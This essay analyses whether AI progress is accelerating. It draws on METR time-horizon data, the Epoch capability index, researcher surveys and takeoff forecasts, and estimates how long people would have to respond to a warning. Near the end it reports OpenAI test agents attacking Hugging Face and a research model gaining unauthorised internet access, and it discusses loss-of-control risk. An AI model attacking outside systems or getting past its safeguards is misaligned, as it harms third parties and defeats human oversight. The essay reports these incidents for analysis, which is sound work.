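If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should eventually appear in what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known record of those capabilities. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

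### Doubling times that depend on the starting date

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling time for three periods, all running up to late 2025.

| Start of period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A chart by Poleg, based on a later METR file with 26 models, shows similar doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

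On a hyperbola, the doubling time has to keep shrinking. The figures appear to fit that, but a single speed-up could also produce them, because the periods overlap and all three include 2024 and 2025. Suppose the horizon doubled every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that. The average for 2023 to 2025 would be about 110 days, so the figures would still fall from row to row, even though growth was one exponential followed by a faster one.

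Growth looks much less regular when the periods are measured separately. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes to about 5. It then rose twelvefold in nine months, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months it reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days.

The burst in the middle may come partly from METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty barely increases with length for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.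 Most of the twelvefold rise fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the horizon probably exaggerates how much AI improved during the burst. That can't explain why growth has stayed fast at longer horizons.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed. The new tasks are most of the reason the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

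### The upper end of the scale

METR calculates each model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made all these curves slightly too shallow. The mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling, which matters little for a trend that covers six or seven doublings.

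The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

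A model's estimated time horizon can even fall when its scores improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve of success rate against task length less steep, so it fell to 50 percent at a longer task length.

For these reasons, METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR cannot tell from the results at what task length the model's success rate would drop to half. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, so from then on the series could not show whether doubling times were still shrinking.

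METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems, the staff considered none of the designs useful. The exponential trend therefore describes work that a computer can check. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimated rather than timed, so the shape of the curve at the top will depend partly on how accurate those estimates are.

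### How many measurements it would take

METR found that an exponential fits the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. This is good evidence against strong acceleration in those years. Under hyperbolic growth with p = 2, for example, a seven-month doubling time would shrink to about three days after six doublings.

Weak acceleration is far harder to exclude. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times. Over that range, a curve with p = 1.1 never differs from the best-fitting exponential by more than about 14 percent. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Even if the errors were independent, METR would need about 85 models, spread evenly over the range, for the bend to typically exceed two standard errors. Its January table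 has 11 models that led the field when they came out.

A longer range would help much more than extra models. Over ten doublings, the largest difference grows to about 35 percent, and around 15 models would be enough. But that requires tasks long enough to measure the later models accurately.

The errors aren't independent either, because every model attempts the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 progressed through horizons of one to four hours, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks. One task in that range with an inaccurate time estimate can shift the measured horizons of several models at once. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was obviously better. The series is too noisy to show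 a trend over a few months, though it can show one over several years.

Which curve fits best also depends on how errors are measured. In minutes, missing a 12-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 72 minutes, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 is an error of only 3.5 minutes. The last few models then determine the best fit, which gives an advantage to a curve that rises steeply at the end. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same weight.

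### The Epoch index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the rise has been roughly linear. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's growth rate as 14 points a year since late 2024. It gives OpenAI's rate, from OpenAI's own version of the index, as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The periods overlap and the versions differ, so the higher rate is weak evidence of further acceleration.

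A straight line on this index can correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 3.7 months.

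The rule comes from models that METR could measure, and it may not hold for more capable ones. If a doubling of task length took only four points at higher levels, the same straight line would mean super-exponential growth in task length. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

This objection weakens the evidence for a straight line more than the evidence for a change in 2024. A smooth change of scale can turn a line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. Both METR's series and the ECI seem to bend in 2024, so something probably did change.

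The most popular explanation for the faster trend is a new way of training. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, connects it with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers make these models with reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up because developers were moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a sizable share of that power.

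A company can make such a shift only once. If it raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training compute to 50 percent over two years, its reinforcement learning compute grows about sevenfold a year, even with a fixed stock of chips. After that, this compute can at most double unless the company buys more chips. If this shift explains the faster growth, the growth rate should fall back afterward, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would rise again. So far the ECI's growth rate has not clearly done either.

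### Curves that assume acceleration

The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, relied partly on extrapolating METR's time horizons. Its timelines model gave considerable weight to a super-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is 40 months.

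The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long criticism of the model later that year. The objections included that the evidence for this particular curve was thin, and that the curve makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable AI is at the start. Suppose a superhuman programmer needs a horizon ten doublings above today's. With a four-month first doubling, the curve reaches that horizon in 26 months. If the target is 20 doublings away, a horizon about a thousand times longer, it takes 35 months. On an exponential, the extra ten doublings would add 40 months instead of nine.

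Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the upward bend, arguing that the horizon must become infinite if AI ever matches people at every task. He is right about the measure, but his argument doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends heavily on both. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 2 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after almost 17 years. If each takes 20 percent less, it does so after 20 months.

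Fitting a hyperbola to data can produce a singularity date even when the data have no singularity. A hyperbola whose singularity is very far off is almost a straight line over a few years. If the data follow a line, the fit therefore keeps improving as the singularity moves further away, and a computer search returns the latest date it is allowed to consider. In the February 2026 essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures connected with AI and counted a measure only if the fit was best at a particular date and worse at later ones.

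Four of the five measures failed this test. The exception was the number of papers about "emergence" in AI on the preprint server arXiv, and Pedersen acknowledges that the date in the essay comes from that measure alone. But a count of papers measures researchers' interest in a topic, which can grow explosively for a few years without AI improving any faster.

### Did progress double in speed in 2026?

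The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent eleven weeks for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

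In its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic had applied a stricter test, which was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It had not found one. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

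METR's figures do not clearly pass this test either. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4. One year of data also cannot show that a faster pace will last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

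Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the redacted details would have given others a roadmap for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

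Even taken at face value, 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes, so it describes another single bend. On a smooth curve, the growth rate doubles after A rises 1,024-fold if p = 1.1, but after only a fourfold rise if p = 1.5. A doubling of the pace within about a year therefore suggests either fairly strong feedback or a change that won't repeat. The next few models should help distinguish these, since strong feedback would soon make the line steeper again. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident about them.

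Several other causes could have contributed. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company that is behind can copy methods that already work elsewhere, so its scores can rise much faster than the best score in the field. The best models' scores have risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, which is consistent with this. Infobae notes METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

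Spending may also have contributed to the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but both could be right, because companies also spend money on experiments, staff and data.

Naam mainly argues that the benchmarks are misleading. In September 2026, after OpenAI first published monthly figures on how often its agents completed real research tasks, he read the results as flat. By November he also had data from Google, and he estimates that AI can do real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The curve in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which had AI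 completing tasks of several months by now, is more than 100 times too high.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. The size of the gap is also weak evidence about the shape of the curve. If horizons on real work were always a thirty-third of those on benchmarks, both would double at the same rate, with real work about five doublings behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

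OpenAI's data look quite different when the horizon is measured at another success rate. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a rough horizon at any success rate.

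| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The 80 percent row is a long extrapolation from two points, but it shows how the same seven months can support both sides. Agents got better at long tasks much faster than they became reliable on short ones. The 50 percent row matters more if people will check the AI's research, and the 80 percent row matters more if the research loop will run without people. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder work of the same length, the figures understate the growth in both rows.

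## What researchers and forecasters expect

Measurements up to late 2026 fit both a steady exponential and the early part of a hyperbola, so expectations about the next few years depend heavily on judgement. Researchers' judgement is useful if they know things outsiders don't, such as which experiments have failed or how much of their own work AI already does, but it adds much less if they all rely on the same few models and charts.

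### Inside and outside the laboratories

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers found the researchers through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops, and recommendations from contacts and earlier participants.

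Most participants (17) expected AI to first become very good at coding, then take on larger parts of research, and eventually work without people. Participants disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common constraint was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished running experiments from having good research ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

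Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. A former laboratory researcher said people inside the companies were confident because they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't show how much of the divide comes from better information and how much from selection and incentives.

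Not everyone agreed with their group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual, observable change. Another frontier company researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which nothing is visible. But for practical planning, they assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and thought it might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours. This is ordinary exponential growth, and it would reach 40 hours in spring 2027.

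Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so about six in seven did not take part, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and the team used Claude to sort participants into some of them. The counts are also inexact. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results section, the figure is only half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but not of how many researchers hold each view.

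### The chance of a sudden speed-up

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on AI acceleration with the Forecasting Research Institute, questioning eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with a record of accuracy on general forecasting questions. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median answer was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought post-training improvements were the part of AI development most likely to accelerate sharply, and neither expected much acceleration in physical computing power.

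The deadline makes this event harder to achieve than "a threefold acceleration by 2029" suggests. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress kept its old pace in 2027, it would have to run at five times that pace throughout 2028 to average three times the old pace over both years. Someone who expected an explosion to begin in late 2028 could therefore give a very low answer.

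A threefold acceleration would also not establish the shape of the curve, because a single large increase in spending could cause it. On a smooth curve, the growth rate triples after effective compute rises ninefold if p = 1.5, but only after it rises 59,000-fold if p = 1.1.

METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5 percent. METR concludes that testing AI on such projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Even under this assumption, though, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, perhaps partly because of the early deadline. Experts put the chance above one half only when they supposed that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters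 remained much more sceptical even then.

The two groups differed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5 percent for every event, and the experts' were above 18 percent. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The medians could easily have come out differently, because each group was small and answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

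The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, reports that 53 percent of respondents to a much larger survey, the 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 percent likely. The survey defined an explosion as AI automating most research and development, with the resulting feedback making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. That is a bigger speed-up than METR's, but the definition sets no date by which the explosion must happen, so a person could consistently give it a 60 percent chance and METR's event a 5 percent chance.

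### From automated research to superintelligence

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a more than 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model sooner, within a year or two.

His evidence is that AI has improved very quickly on a range of research tasks. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In an Anthropic test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up grew from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI is still behind human researchers at improving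 other models after their initial training. On a test of this in spring 2026, the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, while models tuned by human researchers scored 51 percent.

Clark argues that AI could automate its own development without being very creative, because most progress in the field comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. He doesn't think AI can produce radical new ideas yet, and he gives examples that weaken his own argument. In one, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, of which they judged one interesting.

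Clark's argument is weak where it moves from engineering to research judgement. Most of his examples have a score that a computer can calculate, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering for two open-ended projects and then failed on judgement. Clark also gives his 60 percent probability only for a milestone, not for any particular pace afterwards, and he accepts that a system without new insights would advance itself more slowly. In the software models, AI could meet his deadline with r below 1, in which case progress would jump to a higher pace and then gradually slow.

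As Field and colleagues described it to interviewees who had not read it, *AI 2027* depicts AI advancing from roughly general intelligence to superintelligence during 2027, while AI systems do first most and then all of the research. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year or less after coding is automated.

They were much less certain about when it would begin. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025), one of Eli Lifland's models gave 2027 as the median date for a superhuman coder, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2039. The May update to that model moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026–2052. In December the group replaced its approach with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which shifted the median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years from the April figure. The group attributes more of this shift to better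 modelling than to new evidence about AI.

A later start does not by itself imply a longer takeoff, because the same one-year takeoff could begin in 2027 or in 2035. But the group moved the start date mainly because it changed how it models the automation of AI research, which also determines the speed of takeoff. If better modelling can move the start date by several years, the one-year estimate for the length of takeoff must be sensitive to it too.

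Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. They expect AI to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. They think the evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion, but they give no overall probability of one. They judged that AI's contribution to research productivity had not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though newer systems were probably getting close.

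They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That result depends heavily on where r falls within the range. If software efficiency starts by tripling each year and researchers never duplicate one another's work, a tenfold speed-up takes about 1.7 years when r = 1.9, but almost five years when r = 1.2. It could come sooner if full automation produced a large initial jump, as Davidson and Houlden expect.

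Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition might not hold. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed, and they know of no direct measurements of how much long training runs or hard-to-automate tasks would slow the loop. Data might also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. AI research can partly avoid this shortage because an agent can test a change to a program and learn from the result, whereas in biology such feedback is slower and more expensive. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything.

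### Broad and gradual automation

The economic researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect automation to spread through the whole economy, with AI research as one part of it, over a longer period than in *AI 2027*. This fits their work with Anson Ho on returns to research, in which a feedback loop through the whole economy can accelerate even when returns are too low for a loop through research alone to do so.

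The label "gradual" is misleading if it suggests steady growth. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu thought explosive economic growth was more likely than not once AI is capable enough. They had in mind growth of 20 percent a year, which would double world output every 3.8 years. Christiano would call that a slow takeoff, though the world economy has never sustained growth that fast.

Others expect gradual change because they see automated research as a continuation of today's tools. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025 and notes that some observers regard AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The company researcher who expected gradual change told Field and colleagues that many people wrongly imagine that self-improvement isn't happening today and will suddenly start one day.

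Automation probably has no single starting moment, but it can still move quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic is reporting on itself, and the remaining tasks may well be harder. But if the figures are roughly right, a continuous process automated about a quarter of the work in five months. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, said publicly in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

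### What counts as an explosion

Some of these people would disagree less if they used the same definitions. The last column of the table shows whether a single lasting jump to a faster exponential would be enough.

| Source | What has to happen | Would one lasting jump be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less | yes, if large enough |
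| 2023 AI Impacts survey | Technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years | yes |
| METR | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | yes |
| Field and colleagues | Each generation of AI builds the next one faster than the last, eventually without people | no |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Growth is faster than exponential | no |

So the majority for an "intelligence explosion" in the 2023 survey doesn't show that most respondents expect hyperbolic growth. The interviews don't establish whether researchers expect exponential or hyperbolic growth either. Field and colleagues list one definition in which self-improvement results in "exponential growth" and another, in their interview questions, in which it results in "explosive growth". In both definitions, each step is faster than the one before, which ordinary exponential growth does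 not require.

Journalists and essayists use the terms even more loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports industry leaders' claim that the singularity has arrived, and defines it as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, any measurable help from AI in building AI would qualify. Meyer's *The Intelligence Explosion* describes a *Science* article in which James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that an intelligence explosion may already be under way but looks nothing like the familiar story of a singularity.

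Other disagreements are about facts and would remain even if everyone used the same terms. They include whether small experiments can predict what works in the largest models and whether AI can learn to choose good research problems. METR's two groups also disagreed about how quickly better AI would change energy use and other parts of the physical world, and evidence about AI research alone would not settle that.

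### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The joint assessment by Chan and colleagues adds little evidence independent of the models already described, despite its prominent authors. They include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who built several of the software models, and Anton Korinek, who worked with Davidson on the innovation network. For its judgement that AI is approaching the threshold, the assessment cites Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom call their own calibration very loose. The assessment is more useful for showing the range of people who take the argument seriously, including several with access to unpublished work inside companies.

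It is hard to know how much to discount forecasts for commercial interest. Four of the 22 authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft among their affiliations. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, but they still have a financial stake. A forecast of very rapid progress can attract investors. However, these authors also call for outside scrutiny of their companies, so salesmanship does not fully explain their position. Academics have a professional reason to forecast slower progress if their colleagues ridicule the subject.

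Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster who works at METR, has publicly acknowledged underestimating AI capabilities more than once. Naam estimates that by November 2026 the *AI 2027* curve was more than a hundred times too high for real research tasks. Forecasters can underestimate how well AI systems will score on tests while overestimating what the same systems will accomplish at work.

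Forecasters can underestimate progress even when it is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months and it actually doubles every four. After two years, the real horizon is about six times as long as the forecast, although both curves are exponential. A run of such errors is a reason to expect faster progress than the forecaster does, but it isn't evidence about whether doubling times will keep shrinking.

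Forecasts of the feedback itself have almost no track record. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would speed up research inside companies about twofold in early 2028, when models might have time horizons of six months, and that the curve would bend upward from there. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides an early test. It implies that AI had already made progress there about 1.7 times as fast, well before anyone had measured a horizon close to six months. If that estimate holds up, the acceleration began earlier than the forecast allowed, and a given speed-up may also take less capable AI than expected. In that case, the same benchmark trend would bend upward sooner.

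## How much time each model leaves for a response

People who disagree about the curve of AI progress also disagree about how long governments and companies would have to act once AI started to look dangerous. This response window runs from a usable warning of a dangerous capability until the capability arrives. A warning is usable only if it reaches people who believe it and can act on it.

### From warning to danger

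Let capability start at 1 today and grow at an initial rate of ln 2, or 69 percent, a year, as in the earlier examples. A warning comes when capability reaches 10, and it becomes dangerous at 1,000. For p above 1, the growth equation gives a window, in years, of

(10^(1−p) − 1,000^(1−p)) / ((p − 1) ln 2)

On the exponential, the window is the time capability takes to double 6.6 times.

| Curve | Years until the warning | Response window |
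|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3 | 6.6 years |
| p = 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 years |
| p = 1.5 | 2.0 | 10 months |
| p = 2 | 1.3 | 52 days |
| Exponential, ten times as fast | 0.3 | 8 months |

The levels of 10 and 1,000 are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real levels, and they differ from one danger to another. For example, AI may help attackers break into computers long before it could escape human control.

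The gap between 6.6 years and 52 days comes from both the p = 2 curve's higher growth rate at the warning and its acceleration afterward. At the warning, its growth rate is ten times what it was at the start. The faster exponential has that same growth rate, with capability doubling every five weeks, and leaves eight months to respond. The higher growth rate therefore cuts the window tenfold, from 6.6 years to eight months, and further acceleration cuts it almost fivefold again, to 52 days.

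A mild hyperbola can therefore be much safer than a fast exponential, since at p = 1.1 the window is more than six times as long as on the faster exponential. Growth that slows down can also leave little time. Davidson and Houlden's software loop with r = 0.7 produces over three years' worth of software progress in its first year.

The exponential and the p = 1.1 curve look nearly alike when the warning comes. The p = 1.1 curve reaches the warning only about four months before the exponential does, but it reaches the danger level 2.8 years before. Someone who waits until they can tell the curves apart from the data will use up much of the time left to respond.

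The shape of the curve matters more for deciding which preparations gain time. On the exponential curve, acting today instead of waiting for the warning adds 3.3 years to the window, and so does better protection that raises the danger level from 1,000 to 10,000. On the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, acting today adds 1.3 years, while the better protection adds eleven hours. The real difference would be smaller because no research cycle can shrink to nothing. Still, the steeper the curve, the more time an early start gains compared with stronger defences later.

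### Reaction times in 2026

An incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how long people take to notice a problem, explain it and respond. On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack and told the public the next day.

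On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, an independent research organisation, published theirs the same day. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

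The table shows how far capability would have risen by each date if the attack had been the warning at level 10. It assumes the pause had no effect on growth.

| Date | Event | Exponential | Ten times as fast | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises its agents were responsible | 10.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause | 10.7 | 21 | 36 |
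| 26 August | Full reports appear | 10.9 | 24 | 79 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | 11 | 25 | 112 |

With p = 2, capability would have reached 1,000 on 1 September, six days after the reports came out. When they came out, it would have been below a tenth of the dangerous level, so the capability level alone would have given little sense of how soon the danger would arrive.

This is one incident at one company. An attack on another business attracts more attention than a rising benchmark score, so people might react more slowly to a subtler warning.

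OpenAI paused its most advanced training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October. Outsiders took longer to check the company's safeguards. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

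Laws take much longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, took about a year, from January 2025 to January 2026. By 10 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which is only the first step in passing a law, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

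Between the proposal of the EU's act and its entry into force, a quantity that doubled every year would have grown almost tenfold, and one that doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, would have grown about 900-fold. Lawmakers would have time to make either law in a window of 4.2 or 6.6 years, but not in eight months. If they wait for a warning, they would therefore be too late under both the fast exponential and the steep hyperbola.

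### Learning from early failures

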